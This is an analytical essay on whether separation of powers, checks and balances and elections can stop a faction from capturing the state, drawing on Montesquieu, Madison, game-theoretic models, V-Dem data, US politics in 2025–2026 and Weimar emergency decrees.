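# Whether separation of powers and elections can prevent a faction from capturing the state

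## The safeguards and the ways they are attacked

Constitutional democracies divide power among several bodies and hold regular elections, partly so that a movement that wins one election cannot keep power for good. To stay in power permanently, a movement that holds the government and perhaps most of the seats in the legislature must still get past any branch it does not control, the judges, the rules for changing the constitution, the next election, and the soldiers and officials who would have to carry out its orders. Each of these safeguards has worked in some countries and failed in others.

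In *The Federalist 10*, one of the newspaper essays of 1787–88 defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison defined a faction as a number of citizens, "whether amounting to a majority or minority of the whole", whom a common passion or interest sets against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. The definition does not depend on size or ideology, so a party with 60 per cent of the vote can be a faction, and so can a clique of officers. A faction has captured the state once no institution or election can realistically check or remove it. Winning office and enacting a programme that half the country hates both fall well short of capture.

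Separation of powers means that different bodies make the laws, carry them out and judge cases under them. Checks and balances are the powers each body has to block, investigate or remove the others. The two ideas conflict slightly, since a president who can veto a bill takes part in lawmaking. Madison argued in *The Federalist 48* that this mixture was necessary because departments with no control over one another could not stay separate in practice.

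Countries also differ in how they connect the executive to the legislature. In a presidential system, voters choose the head of government separately, for a fixed term, and the legislature can normally remove a president only by impeachment. In a parliamentary system, the government stays in office only while it has the confidence of a majority in the legislature. A movement that wins a parliamentary majority therefore also gains the executive, though the same majority can quickly dismiss its leader. A president may face a hostile legislature from the first day but is much harder to remove.

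### Montesquieu: power as a check on power

The French jurist Montesquieu gave the best-known statement of the doctrine in *Of the Constitution of England*, a chapter of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He did not invent it, and Vile's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* (1998) traces much of the chapter to English writers of the time and to John Locke.

Montesquieu states his premise two chapters earlier, in a passage that the National Constitution Center reprints. He argues that everyone who holds power tends to abuse it and push it as far as it will go, so power has to check power. He defines liberty as the peace of mind of people who believe themselves safe, and asks which combinations of power would destroy it. In his account, a person or body that both makes and executes the laws can pass tyrannical laws in order to apply them tyrannically. A judge who also legislates has arbitrary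 control over life and liberty, and a judge who also commands the executive can behave as an oppressor.

Besides separating the three functions of government, Montesquieu gave each body a way to check the others. In his scheme, the legislature has two chambers, one for the nobles and one for the people, and either can reject what the other proposes. The executive, a monarch, can reject bills but not write them. The legislature cannot halt the executive's daily work, but it may examine how ministers have carried out the laws and punish them. It should also grant money and command of the army for only one year at a time. If it granted either permanently, the executive would no longer need it, and the legislature would lose its control over the executive.

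Montesquieu's discussion of Venice matters most for the question of capture, because separate offices did little there when one group filled them all. One council legislated, a second governed and a third judged, but all their members came from the same body of nobles. As a result, he wrote, the three made up almost one and the same power.

For a similar reason, Montesquieu rejected an executive drawn from the legislature. He thought it would end liberty because the same people would share in both powers. Parliamentary government now works roughly this way, and his objection has not held up well. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks Denmark, Sweden and Norway highest for liberal democracy, and all three have parliamentary governments. Something besides the formal separation of executive and legislature must be restraining those governments. Montesquieu himself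 suspected that formal separation was not enough in England. *The Spirit of Separate Powers in Montesquieu* (2009) draws attention to his worry that the "extreme" liberty of English political life could undercut the legal separation that protected it.

### Madison: size, paper limits and ambition

Madison took up a harder case, in which most voters belong to the faction. In *The Federalist 10* he first ruled out removing the causes of faction. He argued that abolishing liberty would be worse than faction itself, and that citizens who reason fallibly and own different amounts of property will never all share the same opinions and interests. He therefore looked for ways to control faction's effects.

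Madison argued that a minority faction can obstruct the government and disrupt society, but that the majority will defeat it by regular vote. This assumes that the majority can act together. If the opposition splits and the electoral system gives the largest minority most of the seats, a regular vote can put a minority faction in office.

Voting does not protect against a majority faction, so Madison relied on the size of the country. A large republic contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for invading the rights of others. If it does, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together, and distrust grows with the number of people who must agree to a dishonourable plan. He added that a large electorate would probably choose better representatives, but admitted that people "of factious tempers" may win the votes and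 then betray the voters. I think most readers would agree that the argument about coordination has aged worst, since a nationwide party exists to help scattered supporters find one another.

Most of the American states defined each branch's powers in their constitutions and relied on these written limits, which Madison called "parchment barriers". He cited Virginia and Pennsylvania as evidence that such limits were not enough. Virginia's constitution expressly forbade mixing the three departments, yet Thomas Jefferson, who had governed the state, reported that all the powers had ended up with the legislature. The governor and judges depended on it for their pay, and some also depended on it to stay in office. When legislators took over executive or judicial business, they could pass their decision as an act, which bound everyone else. Jefferson wrote that an assembly of 173 despots would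 be as oppressive as one despot. In Pennsylvania, an official council of censors reviewed the legislature's record in 1783 and 1784 and found that it had passed laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts.

The remedy is in *The Federalist 51*, which both Madison and Alexander Hamilton claimed to have written, though internal evidence points to Madison. Those who run each department need the constitutional means to resist encroachment and a personal motive for using them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so that an official who defends the powers of the office is also defending his own standing. Several design rules follow:

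- The members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and no control over their pay. Judges are an exception on appointment, because permanent tenure soon ends their dependence on whoever chose them.
- The legislature, as the strongest branch in a republic, should have two chambers with different modes of election, and the weaker executive needs fortifying against it.
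- A federal system divides power between two levels of government before dividing it again within each, which gives a "double security".

Madison called all of these "auxiliary precautions" and considered the government's dependence on the people the primary control. The precautions also rest on the assumption that officeholders will care more about the powers of their office than about the success of their side. Party loyalty can make that assumption false.

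### Coups, self-coups and incremental takeovers

Madison feared the legislature most. The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* notes that this may surprise readers now that the presidency has grown. Most modern attacks on democracy from within have come from chief executives. The standard classification of such attacks comes from the political scientist Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016).

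A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state elites to oust the sitting executive. It bypasses constitutional checks, so the first safeguard against it is the willingness of other soldiers, police and officials to refuse to cooperate. Coups against democracies have become much rarer since the 1960s. The share of successful coups accompanied by a promise of early elections and a return to democracy rose from 35 per cent before 1990 to 85 per cent afterwards. These promises have meant little, since coup-makers or their favoured candidates won half of the post-coup elections that Western observers rated acceptable.

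In a self-coup, a freely elected chief executive suspends the constitution and gathers power all at once. Bermeo counts five in the 1990s, including Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992, and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. The immediate targets are the legislature and the courts. Their ability to resist depends first on whether they refuse to accept their own suspension, and soon afterwards on whether the security forces will enforce it.

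The incremental takeover, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, has become the more common form. An elected government weakens the checks on it one by one, and each change either passes some kind of vote or comes as a legal decree from a freely elected official. In Ecuador, for example, President Rafael Correa proposed a constituent assembly in 2007, and 82 per cent of voters endorsed it in a referendum. The assembly forced Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking. A new constitution followed in 2008 with 64 per cent support, and then new rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. By 2013 Correa's party held 73 per cent of the seats, while its strongest competitor held under 9 per cent. The party could now amend the constitution alone, since amendments required a two-thirds vote, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential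 term limits.

If Correa had sent Congress home by decree, the act would have looked much like a self-coup. Instead, an elected assembly did it, so the encroachment took the form of law, the same thing Jefferson complained about in Virginia.

Formally, a faction taking over the state step by step first needs votes in the legislature, and then has to get past the courts and the rules for constitutional change. But the press often comes under attack earlier. Nord and colleagues describe freedom of expression as often the first "domino" to fall. They classify 44 countries as losing democracy in 2025. Government censorship of the media had worsened in 32 of them and repression of civil society organisations in 30, while the legislature had become less able to investigate the government in 20. These figures cover military regimes as well as elected ones, and they show how widespread each kind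 of attack is, not the order in which the attacks happen.

Bermeo explains why resistance to this kind of attack is often weak. Changes to district boundaries or electoral commissions seem too obscure to provoke mass protests, and judges and journalists who object are easy to dismiss as special interests or relics of a discredited order. The method also tends to appear where a majority already supports the government and the opposition is divided. Bermeo is cautious about inferring motive, however. Correa's three elected predecessors had all lost office early, so some of his changes were defensive, and his government's programmes cut poverty and inequality. Some institutions that come under attack have also shielded corrupt politicians. Weakening a check is therefore not proof of a faction at work. A better test is whether opponents could still win office and undo the change. In Ecuador,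 the government still faced pressure from opponents. After mass protests and defeats in local elections, Correa announced in 2015 that he would not stand in 2017.

Democratic decline by legal means can also be fast. Nord and colleagues judge that the United States lost as much democracy in 2025, the first year of President Trump's second term, as countries in the current wave of decline typically lose in about a decade. They find only six larger one-year declines since 2000, five from military coups and one from a self-coup in Tunisia.

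### How V-Dem measures limits on the executive

Those comparisons rest on data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two halves. One measures electoral democracy, which includes clean elections, wide suffrage, elected officials, and freedom of association and expression. The other covers individual liberty and equality before the law, and includes separate indices for legislative and judicial constraints on the executive.

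The V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) lists the indicators behind its measures of legislative and judicial constraints on the executive. The legislative measure combines four: executive oversight, whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice, whether it questions officials in practice, and the role of its opposition parties. The judicial measure combines five: the independence of the high court, the independence of lower courts, the government's compliance with each, and whether the executive respects the constitution. Nearly all of these indicators concern conduct rather than constitutional text, which fits Madison's argument that limits written on parchment are not enough.

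A statistical model extracts what the indicators in each group have in common. The institute publishes a "uniqueness" score for each indicator, which is the fraction of its variation not shared with the others. The score for legislative investigations is 0.274, so nearly three quarters of its variation is shared with the rest of the group. The score for questioning officials is 0.523. One plausible reason for the higher score is that ministers can answer questions in a parliament that never seriously investigates them.

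None of the nine indicators covers whether soldiers would obey an unlawful order, so this defence against a coup cannot be assessed until someone attempts one. V-Dem can also date an attack too late. Nord and colleagues record an episode of decline when annual changes of more than 0.01 add up to more than 0.1, but they apply this rule only to the electoral index, so a government could subdue its courts for some time before an episode was recorded. Scholars also dispute how far expert ratings can be trusted.

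### Three senses of success

A safeguard can succeed by deterring attacks. This may be its most valuable effect and is certainly the hardest to observe, because a country without attacks may have strong courts or may have had no leader who wanted to attack them.

It can also succeed by stopping an attack short of democratic breakdown, the point where a country no longer meets the minimum standard for a democracy. Nord and colleagues call this "breakdown resilience" and list five current cases: Botswana, Brazil, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland. Poland's decline began in 2015 under the Law and Justice party and reversed after the opposition won in 2023, though its score has yet to return to the 2015 level. In Botswana, the 2024 election removed a party that had governed for nearly six decades.

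Democracy may also break down and then return, which the same researchers call bounce-back resilience. Mauritius slipped just below the threshold for electoral democracy in 2023, changed its government at the 2024 election, and was an electoral democracy again in 2025. Zambia recovered after the opposition won in 2021, but by 2025 its new government had eroded enough rights that V-Dem again placed the country just below the threshold. This literature counts a decline followed by recovery within about five years as a U-turn. Zambia still technically qualifies, so a country can be classed as a U-turn even if its recovery does not last.

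Elections brought about most of these reversals, but this does not show how much credit the safeguards deserve. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs democracies that survived an attack by their own leaders with similar ones that did not. It finds that the leaders who failed had made critical errors, including major policy blunders and miscalculations, while those who succeeded mostly avoided or contained such errors. On that reading, the surviving democracies owed much to luck. But a leader who blunders loses office only if someone still has the power to remove him, as someone did in the democracies that survived.

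## Dividing power between branches when one party holds them all

Madison counted on ambitious officials to keep one another in check. He left open how well this rivalry protects the public, and what happens when officials in different branches would rather work together. In the 1990s, three economists studied both questions with a model of politicians who steal from the treasury. In their model, a second branch can protect the public well if the two branches cannot strike a deal, but political parties are very good at arranging such deals.

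### One ruler, two bodies and a treasury

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, describe a constitution as an incomplete contract. It specifies who may make decisions but not what they will decide, which leaves officeholders room to enrich themselves. Voters can punish them only afterwards, by voting them out. The argument is easiest to follow in a simplified version with made-up numbers.

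Suppose a single ruler controls revenue of y a year. The ruler can take all of it once and lose office, or take a smaller sum r every year and keep winning re-election. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the ruler puts on next year's money relative to this year's. Taking r every year is then worth r + dr + d²r + … = r/(1 − d). The ruler will choose restraint only if this is at least y, so voters must accept losing at least (1 − d)y a year. With y = 100 and d = 0.8, that is 20. If voters accepted a loss of only 15, the steady income would be worth 75 to the ruler, who would take the 100 at once instead.

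Voters must let the ruler take more when the ruler cares less about the future. At d = 0.5 the minimum is 50, and a leader in a final permitted term may be in roughly that position. The minimum also rises if a ruler who takes everything still has a chance q of surviving the next election. It becomes (1 − d)y/(1 − qd), so with d = 0.8 and q = 0.75, voters must accept losing 50 a year. A ruler who is certain to survive can take the full 100 every year, which in this model amounts to capture of the state.

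Persson and colleagues argue that when a legislature shares power with the ruler, checks and balances work if the two have conflicting interests and neither can make policy without the other. For example, the executive might decide whether to raise any money beyond the cost of public services, while the legislature decides who receives it. If the executive approved an extra 100, the legislature would keep it all, and voters would then dismiss both. Even a small perk of office, say 1 a year, is worth 5 to the executive over time, so it refuses to raise the extra money. The legislature then has nothing to steal and also settles for 1 a year. The public loses 2 a year, compared with 20 under a lone ruler.

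Persson, Roland and Tabellini's working paper *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997) describes a second benefit. Officials know things that voters do not, and two bodies can bring this knowledge into the open. A minister can tell the public that a bridge costs 50 when it costs 30, but the same claim is riskier in front of a committee whose members can see the accounts and would gain from exposing the false figure.

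Dividing power can also make things worse. Suppose both bodies can draw on the same revenue and neither needs the other's consent. Voters then have to make restraint worthwhile for each body separately. If each takes r a year, a body that turns to theft can grab the 100 − r that the other leaves, so r/(1 − d) must be at least 100 − r. At d = 0.8, each body needs about 16.7 a year, and the public loses about 33 in total, compared with 20 under a single ruler. Economists call this a common pool problem. According to the working paper, a badly designed separation of powers can harm voters in this way. The requirement for joint consent protects the public, and adding offices without it can increase the public's losses.

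Collusion removes the benefit of dividing power even when the formal rules require consent. The executive refused to raise the extra 100 because the legislature would have kept it. If the legislature can promise the executive a share, and the executive trusts the promise, the two can plan the theft together. Voters must then leave them a joint 20 a year, the same amount they would have left a single ruler. The Venetian councils Montesquieu described had the same weakness.

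Promises of this kind are hard to enforce between strangers who will never deal with each other again. A party makes them much easier to keep, because it can reward a loyal legislator with a nomination, campaign money or a job after leaving office, and because its members expect to work together for years.

### Dahl's objection

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl agreed with Madison that a free country needs leaders who can control one another, but denied that Madison had shown this to require a constitutional separation of powers like the American one. He thought Madison exaggerated how much officials can restrain one another and underrated the checks that exist in any society with many independent groups. In such a society, the government meets resistance from unions, churches, businesses, local politicians and newspapers without a constitution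 having to create it. Dahl also gave weight to the beliefs politicians acquire growing up, including that some things are simply not done.

This helps explain why the Scandinavian democracies do well without a separately elected executive, and why countries that copied the US Constitution did not reliably get the same results.

But independent groups restrain a government best when people's loyalties cross, so that a churchgoer may also be a union member and vote differently from the neighbours. Dahl's argument is therefore weaker if most groups line up behind one of two parties, because society then has far fewer separate sources of resistance, even with the same number of organisations. Organised groups also need somewhere to take their objections. A union with a million members can do more if there is a court where it can sue, or a chamber of the legislature that its allies might win.

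In *Professor Sullivan*, an interview published by the European Center for Populism Studies, Sullivan reaches a conclusion close to Dahl's about the United States today. He calls the weakness of American checks "not a constitutional problem but a political problem" and traces it to polarisation, unified government and officials who no longer act in good faith toward other institutions. The two kinds of problem overlap, however, because constitutional rules affect how often one party wins full control of government.

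### Parties as the real rivals

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that American lawmakers mostly compete with the president on behalf of their party rather than Congress, so how strongly Congress checks a president depends on who won the last election. Under divided government, partisan rivalry gives lawmakers the motive to check the president that Madison wanted them to have, but this motive largely disappears under unified government. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, Levinson and Pildes pointed out that one party had controlled the whole government more often than not since 1832, though civics textbooks treat this as the exception. They also expected little help from the courts, since judges tend to uphold what a president does with the approval or silence of Congress.

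Drutman (2018), in *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, explains why legislators protect a president of their own party. The president is the only politician who runs nationally, and so defines for voters what the party stands for. A White House scandal loses votes for the party's members of Congress, and investigations are likely to produce scandals. As evidence, Drutman lists occasions when Congress did restrain the executive: the Watergate inquiry, the Church Committee's 1975 investigation of domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra hearings. In each case Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. The House had impeached two presidents by the time Drutman wrote, both while the opposing party held the House. It impeached Donald Trump in 2019 and again in 2021, both times with a Democratic majority.

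The pattern is strong, but Drutman overstates it when he calls the separation of powers a dead letter without divided government. Starting in 1941, a committee of the Democratic Senate, led by Harry Truman, investigated waste in a Democratic administration's war contracts. In 2021, ten House Republicans voted to impeach Trump and seven Republican senators voted to convict him, though the Senate vote fell short of the required two thirds. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who admired the work of Levinson and Pildes, had a similar reservation. He noted that Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman, had tried to protect the powers of Congress under a Republican president, but conceded that Specter had little success.

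A few members of the ruling party can embarrass a president, but Congress needs a majority to use most of its formal powers. Levinson and Pildes therefore proposed giving the minority party some tools of oversight during unified government, such as the power to issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents). The minority already has a motive to investigate, and these tools would give it the means. It could also abuse them to obstruct, which is presumably one reason majorities seldom grant them.

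Parties also change the odds that a faction wins every branch. Suppose a faction has an even chance of winning the presidency and each of two legislative chambers. If the contests are independent, it wins all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, and control is split 75 per cent of the time. If all three contests follow the national mood, the faction wins everything 50 per cent of the time and control is never split. Most countries lie in between. If the contests follow the national mood in half of elections and are decided separately by local conditions in the other half, the faction wins all three about 31 per cent of the time.

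Three elected bodies can therefore offer much less protection than their number suggests. Adding a fourth would reduce the 12.5 per cent to 6.25 if its election were independent, but would leave the 50 per cent unchanged if voters chose by party label alone. Constitution-makers can weaken the correlation between results by holding elections in different years. The United States elects a third of its Senate every two years and the whole House in the middle of each presidential term, so a movement has to stay popular for several years to hold all three. But correlated results also let voters dismiss a faction from several offices on one day.

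### When the ruling party disagrees with itself

All of this assumes that a party acts as one. Gregory Elinson, a legal scholar, objects that many fights over the separation of powers take place inside parties. His main example in *party divisions and separation of powers* (2020) is health care. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2016 after promising for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, but they repeatedly failed to do so. The most conservative members wanted to repeal the whole law, while moderates insisted on a replacement that would keep their constituents insured. In the end, the party agreed only to eliminate the individual mandate, the requirement to have insurance.

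In terms of the coin-toss example, the faction won three bodies but did not control them, because it still needed consent from people who shared its label but disagreed with part of its programme. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, goes further and argues that such conflict has helped to protect the American republic. In his account, rules and incentives, including rules about campaign finance and candidate selection, make members stick together or let them go their own way. He rejects the idea that partisanship is a fixed part of a politician's character.

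The tools that hold a party together are often obscure. Leaders of the majority decide which bills reach the floor and which amendments members may offer, so they can prevent a vote on a question that splits the party. Under a custom called the Hastert Rule, Republican leaders in the House bring up only bills that most Republican members support. Leaders also raise large sums for loyal candidates, though a rebel with a national following can raise money without them. An incumbent in a closely divided state has to weigh what the party's most committed voters want against what everybody else wants.

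Disagreement within a party can also weaken Congress. After Democrats won the House in 2018, divisions among them delayed an impeachment inquiry into Trump for months and narrowed the charges. Elinson concludes in *The Merits of Faction* that whether government is unified or divided does not reliably predict how the branches will behave. A fragmented majority may refuse to pass the president's agenda, but it may also fail to defend the legislature's powers.

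An important limit of Elinson's argument is that party divisions slow a faction that needs new statutes but do much less against one that can work by decree. Disagreement makes it harder for Congress to act, which helps a president who can act alone. Thirty Republican rebels could stop a bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act, but they would have a harder time stopping an executive order, because Congress would normally have to pass a law against it and then override the president's veto.

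Divisions within the ruling party are also weakest on some of the questions that matter most for capture. Elinson wrote in September 2020, after the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died, when several Republican senators were uneasy about filling the vacancy before the election. He doubted that their leader could hold them together. But in October the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett with only one Republican voting against her, even though Republicans had earlier been unable to agree about insurance.

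### Why voters may give checks away

Voters sometimes vote to remove the checks that are meant to protect them, as Ecuadorians did under Correa. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, by Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, offers an explanation in which voters know what they are doing, rather than being deceived or won over by a strongman's charm.

Acemoglu and colleagues start from the finding by Persson and colleagues that checks reduce what politicians can take for themselves. They point out that a politician who gains little from office is cheaper to bribe. Where a rich and well-organised elite can buy influence outside elections, it may pay a president to drop the redistribution that most voters wanted. A president without checks steals more from the public, but the elite would have to offer a much larger bribe.

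For example, suppose a politician's satisfaction equals the square root of the money they receive, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and betraying supporters reduces it by 3 units. Under strong checks, the president takes nothing from office, so a bribe of 9 adds 3 units and is enough to secure the betrayal. Without checks, the president already takes 144, which gives 12 units. The elite must then raise the total to 225, which gives 15 units, so the bribe has to be 81. If the elite will pay no more than 50, it can bribe the president only when there are strong checks. Voters are then better off without checks if they gain more from redistribution than the 144 the president takes from them.

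Voters are therefore more likely to reject checks where the elite is well organised and where inequality is high, since redistribution is then worth more to the majority. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2011) support this with case studies of Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela and with survey data on the attitudes of Latin American voters. All three countries had left-wing presidents, but Forteza and Pereyra (2017) find that support for weaker checks is not limited to poor voters seeking redistribution. They discuss several strong Latin American presidents, both supporters and opponents of freer markets, who claimed that the country needed radical reform and won popular support for loosening the checks on them. In their account, voters' willingness to remove checks depends on how badly they want a reform that the existing institutions might block.

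The bargain becomes a bad one for voters if they cannot end it. They may reasonably accept losing 144 a year in exchange for a large transfer of income while the president still has to win the next election. But without courts or a legislature to object, the same president can also change the election rules, and voters then lose the 144 whether or not the transfers continue. Voters can see the benefit immediately, while the risk is several years away and depends on what a leader they currently like will do.

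This also complicates the definition of a faction. The majority in the model can reasonably complain that formal checks are protecting a rich minority that works by bribery. Defenders of those checks should answer that complaint, and limits on lobbying and political money may be a better answer than an appeal to Madison.

### The US Congress in 2025

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2024. V-Dem's index of legislative constraints on the executive, which runs from 0 to 1, then fell from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025. Nord and colleagues report that this was by far the largest one-year drop in American history and left the index at its lowest level in more than a century. Two ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 account for much of the drop. Between 2023 and 2025, the score for executive oversight fell from 3.2 to 1.4, and the score for investigations by the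 legislature fell from 3.7 to 2.3. Nord and colleagues interpret the new scores to mean that Congress is unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive. V-Dem's index of judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 in 2024 to 0.84 in 2025.

In 2025 Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, while President Trump signed 225 executive orders, some on subjects as large as foreign aid. These counts are a crude measure of power, because a party that puts most of its programme into a single bill will pass few others. One of the 49 was the tax and spending law of July 2025, which extended the 2017 tax cuts, reduced spending on Medicaid and funded a large expansion of immigration enforcement. The number of orders is more informative, because it indicates how much the president chose to do without asking for a vote.

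The sharpest dispute concerned money. The Constitution allows the government to spend only what Congress appropriates, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the president's freedom to leave that money unspent. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, may withhold the money for 45 days of session while it decides, and must release the money if Congress does not agree. Nord and colleagues write that the Trump administration repeatedly took over Congress's power over spending by cancelling or redirecting money on its own authority. In August 2025, for example, it asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so close to the end of the financial year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, regards this tactic as illegal, though the Supreme Court let the administration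 keep withholding most of the money while the case continued.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, defended the administration's approach by arguing that the 1974 law is unconstitutional and that an appropriation limits what a president may spend without requiring him to spend it all. Trump had said during his campaign that presidents held this power without dispute for most of the country's history. Presidents did sometimes decline to spend money, beginning with Thomas Jefferson, who put off buying gunboats in 1803 because they were no longer needed. But William Rehnquist, later a conservative chief justice, advised the Nixon administration in 1969 that neither reason nor precedent supported a power broad enough to defy an instruction to spend.

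A similar argument arose over oversight. Trump dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies, the officials who look for waste and abuse and report to Congress as well as to their own departments. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. His administration and its supporters replied that the Constitution places the executive power in one elected president, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it. In their view, an official the president cannot dismiss answers to nobody the voters chose, so bringing such officials under control restores accountability. Supreme Court majorities have accepted much of this theory in recent years, so Nord and colleagues understate its standing when they call it a fringe doctrine.

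Defenders also reject the claim that Congress surrendered. Voters gave Republicans the White House and both chambers on a largely common programme, and defenders argue that a majority that agrees with a president need not obstruct him. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in early 2025 that the administration's review of agency spending was ordinary executive work and took nothing from Congress. In July, at Trump's request, Congress itself voted to cancel about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting, using the procedure in the 1974 law.

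Agreement explains a good part of what happened, including the scarcity of hostile hearings, but it explains the withheld money less well. The July vote showed that Republicans could cancel spending lawfully when enough of them wanted to, so holding money back without a vote was most useful where the votes were uncertain. Unified government alone cannot explain the V-Dem score either. Democrats and Republicans have each controlled the whole government several times in the past hundred years, and the index never fell this low. Either Congress yielded more in 2025 than it had under any of those governments, or the experts who supply the ratings judged this one more harshly. Their scores cannot settle which, but the disputes over money and inspectors concern recorded acts and do not depend on the ratings.

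Divisions among Republicans still mattered at times. Matt Gaetz, Trump's first choice for attorney general, withdrew because too few Republican senators would support him. Pete Hegseth became defense secretary only because the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. The president's clearest defeat came in November 2025, over government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Republican leaders in the House did not want a vote on releasing them, but four Republicans joined all the Democrats in signing a discharge petition, which lets 218 members force a bill to the floor. Once a vote was certain, Trump dropped his opposition, the House passed the bill by 427 to 1, and he signed it. Elinson had drawn attention to procedures like the discharge petition. Four rebels were enough because the majority was small, the issue was popular with Republican voters, and almost nobody wanted to be on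 record against it. No comparable revolt forced the administration to release the foreign aid money.

### The 2026 midterms and what a hostile Congress can do

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which will end unified government when they take control in January 2027. *So, About That Election* (Washington Policy Review, 2026) reported that by 8 November they had won 254 House seats to the Republicans' 162, with 19 undecided, and at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, with two undecided. Democrats led the national House vote by 12 percentage points, the largest midterm margin for either party since 1974. According to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), they won even in places where Republicans had tried to prevent it, including at least three Florida districts that the state's Republican legislature had redrawn.

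The contests moved together. All seven Senate seats and all five governor's offices that changed hands went from Republicans to Democrats. Republicans had begun the year with little fear of losing their 53 to 47 Senate majority, partly because Democrats would have to win states that Trump had carried easily. A national swing overcame that advantage in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina on the same day. If voters had chosen each senator on purely local grounds, Republicans would probably have kept the chamber.

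The midterm result matters more to the question of capture than any score from 2025. V-Dem rates the quality of elections only in election years, so its 2025 figures carried over its favourable judgement of the 2024 election. Nord and colleagues described the coming midterms as decisive. Although Congress had been weakened, voters were still able to replace its majorities. The election did not change control of the presidency, which Trump holds until January 2029.

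Democrats first gain the power to investigate, because the majority controls the committees that issue subpoenas. NPR expects inquiries into the independence of the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and into the business interests of the president and his family. A determined administration can still delay them. Congress may vote to hold an uncooperative witness in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can file a civil lawsuit instead, but such lawsuits are slow. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021, when Trump was out of office.

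The Senate can refuse to confirm judges and senior officials, and the president cannot veto a refusal. This is probably the strongest check that Democrats will have, because the Senate can block his nominees simply by not acting. Trump can fill some executive posts with temporary officials, but he cannot appoint judges for life without the Senate's consent.

Passing legislation is much harder, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if Democrats had won every race still undecided on 8 November, they would have 273 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need the votes of at least 17 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" and that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. The House can impeach him by a simple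 majority, but removing him would require two thirds of the senators present to convict.

The annual budget gives each side something to withhold. Congress must pass 12 appropriations bills to fund the government, and Democrats can refuse money for programmes they oppose or attach conditions to it. If Trump vetoes those bills, parts of the government close and each party tries to blame the other. Democrats' position is weaker when they want the government to spend. If the president claims a right not to spend appropriated money, a new appropriation does not compel him to spend it, and Congress must again rely on auditors and courts. The joint consent in the model of Persson and colleagues would then be needed to start a programme but not to stop one.

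Nord and colleagues report that some observers feared the midterms would matter little because the president now drives most important policy and the Supreme Court has let him bypass Congress more than once. That fear seems too pessimistic for appointments and investigations, but roughly right for policy the president can make by order. How far Democrats push will also depend on how united they are. Six of the seven Senate seats they gained are in states Trump carried in 2024, and the senators who won them will have to answer to many of his voters.

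## Emergency powers and parliaments that give way

An executive that can act by order has its greatest advantage over the legislature in an emergency. A president or cabinet can decide within minutes, while a legislature has to assemble, debate and find a majority. A country facing an invasion or the collapse of its banks may not be able to wait. Most constitutions therefore let the executive act first and the legislature object afterwards. As with executive orders, an emergency measure usually stands if the legislature is too divided to act.

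How much this matters depends on the rules for ending an emergency. The government has to find votes to keep emergency powers that lapse after a few weeks, but if the powers continue until the legislature ends them, its opponents have to find the votes. American law makes this harder by requiring enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 both chambers of Congress voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to build a border wall, but the House could not override his veto. Opponents of his 2025 emergency tariffs had more success in the courts.

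### Germany: rule by decree

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution let the president take emergency measures, suspend seven basic rights and call on the army when public order was in serious danger. He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected lower chamber. A simple majority of the Reichstag could make him withdraw the measures, but Article 25 let him dissolve the chamber.

In July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg used his powers to issue decrees and to dissolve the Reichstag together. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had no majority for his budget, so Hindenburg issued it by decree. The Reichstag voted to repeal the decree, and Hindenburg dissolved parliament the same day. He then issued a revised decree while no parliament was sitting to object. In the September election, the Nazi party went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats disliked Brüning's programme but mostly let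 later decrees stand because they feared what another election would bring.

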